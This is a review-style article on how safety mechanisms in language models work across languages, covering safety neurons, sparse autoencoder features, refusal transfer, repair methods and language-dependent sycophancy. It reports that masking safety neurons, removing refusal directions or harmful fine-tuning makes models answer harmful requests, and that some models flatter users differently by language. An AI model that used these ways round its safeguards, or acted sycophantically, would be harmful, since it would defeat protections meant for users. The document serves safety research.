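Leaving a language out of the training gives better evidence of sharing. After Llama was trained on the other languages but not Bengali, its compliance with Bengali requests fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one test and from 72.9% to 15.2% on the other. The training must have changed something Llama uses to process Bengali, but that may not be the safety neurons, because there was no matching run with random neurons.

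### Neurons common to several languages at once

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, did not use English as the reference language. They studied the feed-forward half of each layer, which Zhang and colleagues had left out. For each neuron they calculated Δ, its average activity on harmful prompts minus that on safe ones, and ρ, the typical spread of its activity within each group. They scored each neuron as z(Δ/ρ) + z(Δ), where z rescales each term so that neurons in different parts of the model are comparable. A neuron scores high if harmful prompts raise its activity by a large amount, both in absolute terms and relative to that spread. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons in each language and called the neurons on every language's list the safety kernel.

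In Qwen3-8B, the kernel had roughly 1,000 neurons, about a fifth as many as one language's list. Two lists of 5,000 drawn at random from about 880,000 neurons would share about 28 on average, and six such lists would almost certainly have no neuron common to all of them. The languages therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce, but the prompts were all translations of one another, which may have raised the overlap.

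Xie and colleagues also tested the kernel and the full lists in the same six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali), a comparison Zhang's team had not made.

| Neurons masked | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 26.5% |
| Random set the size of the kernel | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| Safety kernel | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Each language's full list | 76.8% | 76.4% |

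Masking the kernel had 87% of the full effect in Qwen and 90% in Llama, so the effects are comparable. The other 4,000 or so neurons on each list may still matter. If refusal fails once any large enough part of the mechanism is gone, masking those neurons and sparing the kernel might do just as much damage. The kernel may also contain the strongest neurons, because a neuron near the top of one list is more likely to appear on the others. A random set of neurons is too weak a control to rule out either possibility.

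Three studies have compared shared safety neurons with full sets in Qwen3-8B, and their results differ widely. Zhang's team found that masking the shared neurons had well under the full effect, while Xie's team found that it had nearly the full effect. Miao's team found that disabling the shared neurons did more damage than disabling the full set. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Zhang's team studied attention, which carries information from the words of the request to the place where the reply begins. This step may differ between languages more than the feed-forward computation that follows, as the shared-core design would predict. But the studies also chose neurons differently and masked different numbers of them, so this explanation is only a guess.

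### Safety neurons in models that also read images

Models that take both pictures and text offer a further test, because harmful content can appear in either. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, studied three such models in ten languages. They scored each feed-forward neuron by multiplying its average activity by the size of its outgoing weights, then kept the neurons that ranked in the top 3% for harmful inputs but not in the top 3% for harmless ones.

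In Qwen3-VL-8B, French, Spanish and German shared about 55% to 60% of their safety neurons, whereas Chinese shared only 30% to 40% with the Indo-European languages. Within a single language, the neurons for harmful pictures and for harmful text overlapped by 70% to 80%. By this measure, the set of safety neurons differs more between languages than between text and pictures. Safety neurons were most numerous in layers 20 to 30, and the model tended to be safer in languages with more of them. The correlation between neuron count and compliance was −0.81 when the harm was mainly in the picture and −0.70 when it was mainly in the text.

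Masking the safety neurons raised average compliance from 30.7% to 51.2% for harmful pictures and from 19.6% to 58.4% for harmful text, while performance on mathematics and general image questions barely changed. The training results are much weaker evidence that these particular neurons matter, because training them reduced compliance to 6.2% for pictures and 5.5% for text, while training the same number of random neurons reduced it to 7.7% and 7.3%. Shi and colleagues also report that training the neurons found in German improved safety in French and Spanish more than training those found in Chinese did. Since training random neurons works almost as well, this is only weak evidence of which neurons the languages share.

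*One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same lead author, added the missing control. The researchers first kept only neurons linked to harm in both pictures and text. They then split these into those English shared with at least one other language and the rest, and masked each group.

| Neurons masked | Harm mainly in the picture | Harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
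| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Random | 28.3% | 20.3% |
| Not shared with English | 34.8% | 26.4% |
| Shared with English | 50.4% | 51.0% |

Masking the shared neurons did far more damage than masking the language-specific ones, which favours a shared core with smaller language-specific parts. This evidence would be stronger if the two groups were the same size. "Shared" is also defined loosely, because a neuron shared only by English and French would qualify.

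### Sparse autoencoder features in eight languages

*When Safety Speaks a Language* compared features instead of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, across English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. In every layer and language, the researchers picked the five features whose activity best predicted a harmful reply (harm features) and the five that best predicted a safe one (called harmless features, though they include refusal features). Masking harm features should therefore make a model safer, the opposite effect to masking safety neurons. In Hindi, this masking cut harmful replies from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama and from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen. Some of that drop may be spurious, because the automatic judges counted incoherent text as safe.

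The researchers measured sharing with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of different features across both. Two lists of five with three features in common contain seven different features, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. With lists this short, a single layer can only score 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1, and one more shared feature can move the score from 0.25 to 0.43. The researchers smoothed out these jumps by averaging over about a third of the model's layers at a time. In the last ten layers of Llama, English had an overlap of at most 0.033 with any other language, which is the average if three of those layers have one shared feature and the other seven have none. A low score can still be above chance. Gemma's autoencoders have 16,384 features per layer, so two random lists of five would almost never share one.

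Sharing between languages was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle ones. In Gemma's middle layers, German and Chinese reached an overlap of 0.43 for harmless features. The paper concludes that sharing peaks in the middle layers, before the safety signals, which are concentrated in the late layers. This holds only for Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, sharing was highest in the late layers, at 0.60 for the harmless features of Indonesian and Vietnamese and 0.52 for the harm features of Arabic and Russian.

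English had the lowest late-layer overlap in every model. This could still be consistent with the idea of English as a hub, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much the other languages share with one another. Bengali could share many neurons with English and even more with Nepali. The method may also explain part of English's low overlap. The autoencoders for Llama and Qwen were trained on mostly English text, so they may split English into finer features than other languages. The questions in the other seven languages were all Google translations, which may resemble one another in ways that the English originals don't.

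Qwen's high-sharing group consists of Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, which are mostly unrelated and use four scripts. In Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, Shi and colleagues found that related languages shared more. How closely languages are related may affect which neurons respond to a request but not which few features best predict the reply.

The paper is also inconsistent about which kind of feature is more language-specific. In its results section, harm features become more language-specific in the later layers of Llama and Qwen, and harmless features are more widely shared. In Llama's late layers, the highest overlap between two languages was 0.14 for harmless features and 0.08 for harm features. Yet the discussion section describes harmless features as the more language-specific kind in these two models, and infers that refusal is harder to transfer between languages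 than harm detection. The overlap figures favour the opposite conclusion. They also weaken the paper's explanation for why refusal is universal in some models but not others, because that explanation relies on the discussion section's version.

### Why changing a safety feature can change the language

Some of these interventions made the model switch languages. One intervention on Vietnamese requests suppressed the Vietnamese harmless features in layer 19 and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. Llama kept writing in Vietnamese, but Qwen's share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points.

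This can happen because features are directions, and a safety feature may point partly the same way as a language feature. If the cosine similarity between them is 0.45, adding 10 units of the safety feature also moves the model 4.5 units towards that language. With a similarity of 0.03, the same change moves it only 0.3 units. In Qwen, the features in this experiment had similarities of about 0.45 and 0.47 with the features for their own languages.

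A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers repeated the swap in Qwen using safety features almost perpendicular to the language features (similarities below 0.04). The model kept writing Vietnamese, and harmful replies fell from 19.6% to 17.2%, compared with 15.6% in the original experiment. The safer replies therefore didn't depend entirely on the change of language.

The paper claims that this similarity predicts how much an intervention will disturb the output language, which seems right as a rough guide. When the researchers masked harm features in Llama on MultiJail, English had the lowest similarity (0.18) and the smallest language shift (0.04). But Chinese shifted more than Vietnamese (0.23 against 0.20) despite a lower similarity (0.41 against 0.47).

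This makes a failed transfer ambiguous evidence about whether languages share safety features. If adding a Chinese safety feature to a Vietnamese conversation produces confused text, the languages may use different safety features, or the feature may work in both languages but also push the model towards Chinese.

### Why neurons, features and directions disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because Jaccard overlap gives a lower figure than a simple percentage for the same amount of sharing. Two lists of equal length that share 60% of their items have a Jaccard overlap of 0.43. The 60% overlap between French and Spanish neurons is therefore about the same as the 0.43 overlap between Gemma's German and Chinese features.

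The measured overlap also depends on the length of the lists. If two languages rely on the same 50 neurons but rank them differently, their top-50 lists will contain the same neurons, but their top-five lists might have none in common. This may be one reason why lists of 5,000 neurons share many entries across languages, while lists of five features often share almost none.

Neuron overlap between languages can also differ from the similarity of their directions, because different neurons can add up to the same direction. Suppose English requests activate one neuron that writes (3, 1) to the residual stream and another that writes (3, −1), while Korean requests activate two different neurons that write (4, 2) and (2, −2). Both pairs add up to (6, 0), so the languages have identical directions but no neurons in common. Now suppose both languages use the same two neurons, one writing (1, 0)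 and the other (0, 1), but English activates them with strengths 3 and 1 and Korean with strengths 1 and 3. The neuron overlap is complete, but the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of only 0.6. Languages can therefore have nearly parallel refusal directions even if their safety neurons are partly separate.

The measured overlap between features also depends on how finely the autoencoder divides the model's activity. It may represent harm in English and Korean with one feature, or with two that point in almost the same direction. The Jaccard overlap is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, even though the model is the same. *When Safety Speaks a Language* therefore also compared the features' directions, matching each feature on one language's list with the most similar feature on the other's. For the harmless features of German and Chinese in Gemma's middle layers,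 the average similarity was 0.62.

### Whether shared features can replace each other

A feature that is active in two languages may not do the same job in each. Researchers can test this by running the model in one language while setting the feature to the value it has in the other. If the feature does the same job in both, the output should hardly change. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) ran this test on mathematics problems in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

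Bogdanov and Huang used five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and kept only problems that a model had solved correctly in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The autoencoder allowed 128 active features at a time. They compared two solutions to the same problem in different languages, found the features active in both, copied those features' values from one solution into the other, and checked whether the model's most likely next token changed.

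| Model | Active features in common | Swaps that changed the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14–51% | 13–38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 5–13% |

The ranges cover different layers. Gemma has by far the most shared features, but swapping them often changed its output. Swapping more features causes more disruption, so Bogdanov and Huang also divided the disruption by the number of features swapped. By that measure, averaged over the layers, swapping a feature was slightly more disruptive in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen3-4B, and about three times as disruptive as in Phi. They then trained a second kind of autoencoder to make features more alike across languages. It raised the similarity scores almost everywhere, but made the features easier to swap in only 39 of 78 tests, including every layer tested in the two Qwen models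 and none in Gemma.

These figures probably overstate the effect of language. The same-language comparison copied values from a solution into itself, which can't change anything. Swapping features between two English solutions to the same problem might also often change the next token, because their wording differs. In one Gemma layer, values from a different problem were no more disruptive than values from the same problem in another language, which suggests that many of the common features there reflect the general form of a solution. The features that Bogdanov and Huang inspected mostly responded to things like the punctuation just before an answer.

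Mathematics may also differ from refusal. In the closest equivalent experiment on refusal, Xie and colleagues recorded the safety kernel's average activity while models wrote refusals in English and Chinese, then added it to the same neurons during harmful requests in other languages. Average compliance fell in all three models they tested. The neurons can therefore promote refusal in languages other than those used for the recording, but, as with refusal directions, the added activity might also make a model refuse harmless requests. A stricter test would replace the kernel's activity on a Bengali request with its activity on the English version, for both harmful and harmless requests. If the model still refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, the neurons would probably have the same function in both languages.

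## What safety training in one language does to the others

Masking shared neurons shows that several languages depend on them in a trained model, but it doesn't show what happens when training changes them. If languages share safety components, training in English should also make a model safer or less safe in Hindi or Swahili. This matters to developers because most of their safety data is in English.

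### Removing toxic text in 17 languages

The clearest example of transfer is detoxification, which makes a model less likely to write insults, obscenities and threats. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six open models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. They then had each model continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt, and measured how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Training cut this rate from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model.

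Larger models improved less, perhaps because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' weights. Llama 3's rate fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. All six models also wrote somewhat less fluently after training. But in the one model tested for general ability, scores in four languages other than English hardly changed.

Li and colleagues explain the transfer in terms of individual neurons in mGPT. Each neuron in the feed-forward half of a layer adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream, which makes some words more likely. If the output vector is (0, 2), an activity of 3 adds (0, 6) and an activity of 0.5 adds (0, 1).

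Researchers looking for the neurons behind toxic text trained a classifier on English comments to find a direction from ordinary to toxic text. They picked the 100 neurons whose output vectors lay closest to this direction, then kept the 36 that were active after toxic English prompts. Although they selected the neurons using only English, many of them made related words more likely in several languages. One did this for words about propaganda and corruption in both English and Russian.

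The neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many languages. Lowering the activity of all 36 neurons reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Their activity on toxic prompts fell in every language after the English training. The training therefore seems to have made Spanish text less toxic by suppressing neurons that Spanish shares with English.

The training transferred better to languages that mGPT represented more similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity using 200 toxic prompts and their translations, checking how often the model's activity for a translated prompt was closest to its activity for the English version. This matching accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. The training transferred best to Romance and Germanic languages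 and worst to Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Those four also had the least training text, so how well the model handles a language may matter as much as how similarly it represents that language and English.

The correlation also doesn't mean that making representations more alike will improve transfer. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) made a small model's representations more similar across languages, then trained it in English to classify sentences and tested it in nine other languages. Matching the representations of whole sentences raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points when they then trained only the final classification layer, but made almost no difference when they trained the whole model. Their tasks did not involve safety.

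Detoxification doesn't always transfer between languages. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, fine-tuned models on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time. In Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, training on Spanish reduced toxicity across the test languages by an average of 10.4 points, from a starting level of 23.1, while training on Hindi increased it by 9.6 points. The paper's text reports a reduction of 2.3 points for English, but its results table gives that figure for Arabic and shows an increase of 2.0 points for English.

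These failures are weak evidence against sharing. Training on Hindi also made the model more toxic in Hindi, and training on English made it more toxic in English, so there was no improvement that could have transferred to other languages. Neutral sentences give a model examples of what to write but not of what to avoid, whereas the pairs that Li and colleagues used include both.

### Why refusal may be harder to transfer

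Earlier studies had found that training models to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly to other languages, even Chinese. Suppressing toxic text is arguably simpler than refusing a request because it takes fewer steps. If a model needs certain neurons to write toxic text in any language, weakening them works wherever they are active. English training could strengthen refusal, however, without making Swahili requests more likely to trigger it.

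In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on English safety preferences with DPO and tested it in ten languages. The table shows the share of replies that were not safe in nine of those languages.

| Language | Before | After English training | Share of unsafe replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.7% | 0.6% | 92% |
| Japanese | 7.8% | 2.2% | 71% |
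| Chinese | 3.9% | 1.7% | 57% |
| Bengali | 46.7% | 29.4% | 37% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 3.9% | 36% |
| Urdu | 66.1% | 49.4% | 25% |
| Pashto | 78.9% | 70.0% | 11% |
| Kurdish | 87.8% | 82.8% | 6% |
| Swahili | 93.9% | 92.8% | 1% |

English training reduced unsafe replies in Japanese and Chinese, but it barely helped in Kurdish or Swahili. The figures for the safer languages are imprecise because they seem to rest on only a few unsafe replies. If the test used 180 requests per language, which would fit the figures, Chinese went from seven unsafe replies to three. In Gemma-2-9B, the same training didn't improve safety on this test even in English, so its results are little help in judging transfer.

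Part of the apparent difference between refusal and detoxification may come from the choice of test languages. Li and colleagues could only test languages that their toxicity scorer supported, all of which have at least a moderate amount of training text. Refusal also transferred to several such languages. A fair comparison would require training one model on both tasks and testing both in Swahili.

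Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the transfer of refusal differently, by taking the two Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction and training them with DPO to refuse again. One version used 2,889 English examples, another used the same number in each of 12 European languages, and a third used all of those languages except English. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

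| Model | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.3% | 18.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| Retrained in English only | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Retrained in all 12 languages | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Retrained in all but English | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

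They conclude that English training isn't enough to make a model safe in other languages. That fits the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, which still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian, but not those for the 8-billion-parameter model, which was safer after English training than both the original and the version trained in all 12 languages.

The smaller model may have done so well partly because it switched languages. After English training, the share of its replies in the language of the request fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the larger model almost always replied in the right language. The smaller model could have recognised harm in a Slovenian request and refused in English, without having to write a refusal in Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues don't show that the replies in the wrong language were the refusals, so this is only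 a plausible explanation.

They also retrained the smaller model in one language at a time, using the same amount of data for each. After English training, it answered 6.2% of harmful Latvian requests, compared with 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training helped less in English, where it lowered the rate from 74.7% to 35.0%. This transfer between languages is hard to explain if each language has its own refusal system.

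Safety training didn't consistently transfer better between related languages, although the paper says it did. After training in Italian, 12.4% of Spanish answers were harmful, compared with 0.4% after training in English.

In the study where refusal spread easily between languages, the models had been able to refuse before, so the training may have restored a lost ability, much as therapy in one language can help a bilingual stroke patient's other language. In the study where it spread poorly, Qwen2.5-7B had never refused reliably in Swahili, so there was little for English training to restore. This could explain why the results differed.

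Models that reason before they answer may need safety training in the language of their reasoning too. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* (Al Sahili, 2026), a five-week project, found that translating the reasoning in the training examples worked better than English-only training, often even on English tests.

### How damage spreads

Poppi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on harmful material in one language also weakens its refusals in others. If languages share the components that produce refusals, that would explain why damage can spread more easily than repair, because strengthening those components doesn't help a language whose requests fail to activate them.

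Ordinary training, such as adapting a model to a new language, can also unintentionally weaken refusal. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites research on how learning a new language can break a model's safety. The safety effects of fine-tuning on harmless data in several languages seem to vary (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026, *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*).

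Changes to the late layers may be one cause. Harrasse and colleagues found that further training on one language changed a small model's late layers most, and in several other models safety signals are concentrated in those layers. Training a model to write Arabic might therefore disturb the components that produce refusals. Training can also cause much broader forgetting. Qwen2.5-7B did far worse on an English knowledge test after Sun and colleagues trained all its weights on Japanese factual questions. They didn't test refusal, but there's no obvious reason it would be unaffected.

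Even training on safe replies can make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer the safety behaviour of OpenAI's o1-mini to three smaller models, using a form of distillation that trains a student model on a teacher model's replies. They fine-tuned the students on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, then tested them on a different set of harmful requests.

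| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Maths score before | Maths score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. The damage to Gemma almost certainly spread to languages outside the training data. Its combined rate of harmful answers in Arabic, Korean and Thai rose from 5.6% to 24.2%. Of the three, only Arabic was in the training data, and the Arabic rate would have had to rise by 56 percentage points to account for the whole increase.

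Zhang and colleagues blame the damage mainly on forgetting and on replies they call "boundary" refusals, such as a careful discussion of a controversial historical event. About a third of o1-mini's replies were boundary refusals. A small student model trained on them may learn to discuss dangerous subjects without learning where to stop. Removing these replies from the training data reduced the damage, and in some cases reversed it, but the students' maths scores still fell.

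### What the repairs assume about sharing

Methods for improving safety in languages where it is weak differ in how much they rely on what a model has learned in English. *MPO* proposes reward-gap optimisation, which adjusts how strongly a model prefers safe replies to unsafe ones. If the model favours a safe reply by four points in English but by only one in Swahili, the method trains the Swahili gap to match the English one. This assumes that English preferences are a good standard, but not that the languages share components, and it requires safe and unsafe replies in every language.

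Bu and colleagues base their consistency training on the assumption that English safety training would work in other languages if the model represented requests in those languages as it does English ones. They add a second objective to the English DPO training, which rewards the model when translations of a request produce internal activity in the same direction. This method needs translated requests but no replies in languages other than English.

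The training method measures agreement between languages by taking one vector of length one per language and computing the singular values of the set, which show how much of it lies along each of several perpendicular directions. For two languages with positive cosine similarity c, the values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). A similarity of 0.6 gives 1.26 and 0.63, and a similarity of 1 gives 1.41 and 0. Training increases the largest value relative to the others, which pushes the vectors onto one line.

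The table compares these methods on Qwen2.5-7B. It also includes SDRRL, which trains a model on its own replies in high-resource languages and on translations of those replies. The last two columns are scores on knowledge tests.

| Training | Safe replies, ten languages | English | Kurdish | Swahili | English knowledge | Multilingual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 93.3% | 12.2% | 6.1% | 76.4 | 55.2 |
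| English DPO | 66.4% | 99.4% | 17.2% | 7.2% | 76.2 | 54.6 |
| Reward gap | 65.5% | 81.1% | 42.8% | 4.4% | 75.9 | 52.3 |
| SDRRL | 70.3% | 57.2% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 31.6 | 49.9 |
| English DPO with consistency | 95.9% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 76.3 | 52.7 |

Consistency training was by far the most effective method here, and its main drawback was a 2.5-point drop in multilingual knowledge. Gemma-2-9B's average also rose, from 81.8% to 96.8%, and its multilingual knowledge improved. SDRRL narrowed the safety gap between languages, mainly by raising the weakest ones, but it made the model much less safe in English and cut its English knowledge score by more than half.

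The Swahili result for reward-gap training depends heavily on the measure. Only 4.4% of the model's Swahili replies were safe in this test, but only 0.3% were harmful on another set of harmful requests. The different requests could explain this, but it is more likely that many replies were neither harmful nor a proper refusal. Like the nonsense replies in African languages, these would count as failures in the first test and successes in the second.

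Bu and colleagues acknowledge that reward-gap training may have done worse in their tests than originally reported because they gave every method the same data. It did much better when Liang, Wang and Wang tested it alongside their own method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026). Their method edits a model's weights directly, without the usual gradual training. It assumes that the model already has a good set of safety neurons for English, and that harmful requests in other languages activate those neurons in the wrong pattern.

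The edit is a small change w, chosen to correct this pattern without affecting harmless requests. A simplified version, with single numbers instead of matrices, minimises (xw − d)² + γ(sw)², where x is the neuron's input for a harmful Bengali request, d is the change needed to reach the English activity, s is the input for a harmless request and γ sets how strongly to protect harmless requests. If x is 2, d is 3, s is 1 and γ is 4, the best w is 0.75. The harmful request then gets only half the correction it needs, and the harmless one still changes by 0.75. The correction is therefore hardest when a model represents harmful and harmless requests similarly.

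The table shows the number of unsafe replies to 313 harmful requests in three of the eight languages tested.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: English | Bengali | Hebrew | Llama-3.2-1B: English | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 98 | 48 | 6 | 179 | 109 |
| Weight editing | 3 | 60 | 24 | 0 | 144 | 115 |
| Reward gap | 6 | 25 | 17 | 0 | 152 | 135 |
| Both | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 96 | 109 |

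Weight editing helped in Bengali but made Hebrew slightly worse in Llama-3.2-1B. Combining the two methods usually worked best, which suggests they correct partly different faults. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit alone lowered scores on multilingual maths and knowledge tests by less than half a point.

The model also became safer in English, which Liang and colleagues' explanation doesn't predict. If the edit only made the model treat other languages more like English, its safety in English should have stayed the same. The edit may have made the model more cautious in general.

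The correction seems to need only a few directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, an edit limited to four dimensions left 15.4% of replies unsafe across languages, while one limited to 512 left 16.2%. This is consistent with the model mostly lacking a link to refusal rather than a whole safety system.

### Training only the shared neurons

The repair in *One Anchor for All* (Shi and colleagues) relies more on components shared between languages than any of the other repairs do. It trains only the safety neurons that English shares with at least one other language, about 0.03% of the parameters. The method uses other languages to find these neurons, but all the training examples are in English.

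In Qwen3-VL-8B, this reduced the share of harmful answers across ten languages from 30.7% to 10.0% when the harm was mainly in the picture, and from 19.6% to 6.9% when it was mainly in the text. Training all the weights on English examples was less effective, reducing the rates to 17.7% and 9.3%. Harmful answers also fell in Arabic, Norwegian, Finnish and Russian, which the researchers hadn't used to find the neurons.

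The choice of neurons explains only part of the reduction. Training an equal number of random neurons produced about half to three fifths of it in all three models tested. The extra reduction from training the shared neurons is better evidence for a shared core than the total reduction, because the English examples alone don't explain it. The multilingual study that trained English safety neurons in text-only models had a similar problem with its random control.

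Shi and colleagues also counted needless refusals on 218 harmless questions about pictures. The count rose from 4 to 20 in Gemma-3-4B but fell from 15 to 14 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Scores on multilingual maths fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

Their results for consistency training are weaker than those of Bu and colleagues. The training reduced harmful answers in Qwen3-VL-8B from 27.7% to 17.2% for pictures and from 18.4% to 10.1% for text, on the six languages used for training. The absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. Across all ten languages, consistency training left about 20% harmful answers for pictures according to one automatic judge, but 5.9% according to another. The shared-neuron method did better under both judges.

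### Which design fits the training results

English examples improved refusal in Latvian, Finnish and Arabic, which is hard to explain if each language has a completely separate safety system. A single shared system fits those results better, but then the failure in Swahili would have to come from poor understanding. That is possible, because Qwen2.5-7B does understand Swahili poorly. Still, consistency training raised its safe replies in Swahili from 7.2% to 92.8% with no Swahili replies in the training data. This favours a shared core, with Swahili requests only weakly connected to an ability to refuse that the model already had.

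The layers after the shared core matter too. Bu and colleagues found that consistency training improved safety most when they applied it to the last layers, where it also did the most harm to multilingual knowledge. If the only problem were that Swahili requests didn't reliably reach the core, matching the middle layers might have been enough. Matching the last layers could also make the model more likely to begin its replies the same way in every language, perhaps in English. Bu and colleagues' safety measures wouldn't detect a switch to English because they don't check the language of the reply.

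The case that consistency training or weight editing repaired the link between harm and refusal would be much stronger if the model were shown to still answer harmless Swahili requests. The main tests of both methods measured harmful replies and general ability, but not needless refusals. A model that refused nearly everything in Swahili could score just as well on safety, and a multiple-choice knowledge test might not reveal the problem. Aziz and colleagues included harmless requests when they tested their calibrated steering. It raised refusal of harmful requests far more than refusal of harmless ones, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the link works.

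## Whether values and misalignment carry across languages

Refusing to help with a fraud is right in any language, so researchers can score refusals in every language by the same standard. Values are harder to test because they affect many kinds of answer, from advice about abortion to the choice of whom to save in an accident, and because the best answer to some questions may depend on who is asking. A model may describe good manners differently in Hindi and Portuguese because customs differ among its readers, but if it is honest in Portuguese and invents facts in Hindi, its honesty has not carried across languages.

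Scores alone often can't show whether a model has kept the same value across languages, matched the views of each language's speakers, or failed to understand the questions. Suppose speakers of one language think a driverless car should save the younger of two people 80% of the time, and speakers of another say 60%. A model that chooses the younger person 80% of the time in both languages is perfectly consistent but matches only the first group. A model that answers 80% and 60% matches both groups but would do badly on a test of consistency. But a model that has the 80% preference in both languages, understands only a third of the questions in the second, and guesses at random on the rest would also score 60% there.

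### Opinions in six languages

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, took 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. They told three commercial models from 2024 that a friend held each opinion and asked for the model's own stance. GPT-4o translated the prompts and classified the replies as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. The table shows the percentage of opinions each model agreed with, then the percentage it disagreed with.

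| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 / 4 | 18 / 11 | 11 / 62 |
| Arabic | 21 / 27 | 45 / 0 | 36 / 55 |
| Chinese | 8 / 7 | 18 / 4 | 43 / 13 |
| French | 12 / 9 | 18 / 19 | 43 / 9 |
| Portuguese | 6 / 14 | 10 / 0 | 2 / 45 |
| Spanish | 4 / 33 | 25 / 0 | 35 / 40 |

Gemini agreed with 2% of the opinions in Portuguese and 43% in French. The models ran at their default level of randomness, so some answers would change on a second run in the same language, but that could hardly produce a 41-point gap.

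The models don't seem to be adopting the views of each language's speakers. If they were, they should shift in similar ways, but in Spanish Gemini disagreed with 40% of the opinions and GPT-4o mini with none. Gemini also agreed far more often in Spanish than in Portuguese, and speakers of those two languages seem unlikely to differ so much on these topics. In Arabic, GPT-4o mini again disagreed with none of the opinions. The collection has opinions on both sides, presumably including defences of atheism that many Arabic speakers would reject, so the model was probably avoiding disagreement rather than expressing a local view.

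Aldahlawi and colleagues interpret agreement as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. They suggest that training against it has worked better in English than in languages such as Arabic. The results for GPT-4o mini fit that explanation, but agreement is a rough measure of sycophancy. The opinion belonged to a friend rather than the user, and agreeing with a true statement about the climate isn't sycophantic.

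Political answers can shift between languages in a more recognisable way. Aldahlawi and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Zhou and Zhang that GPT models were more critical of China in English than in Chinese, and that the pattern reversed for topics about the United States. The models seem to be reproducing what people write in each language. That may not be desirable, since a government's record doesn't depend on the language of the question.

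Even where a model should adapt to a culture, the language of the prompt may be a poor guide. Tao and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that models' answers were closest to the values of Western Protestant countries, and that telling a model which culture to consider improved the match in about 75% of cases. The models therefore had information about other cultures that they didn't use by default. But Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) describes a project that gave models conflicting cultural signals through language, place and surrounding context. The models often relied on shallow cues, so an answer that seems to suit a culture may reflect little understanding of it.

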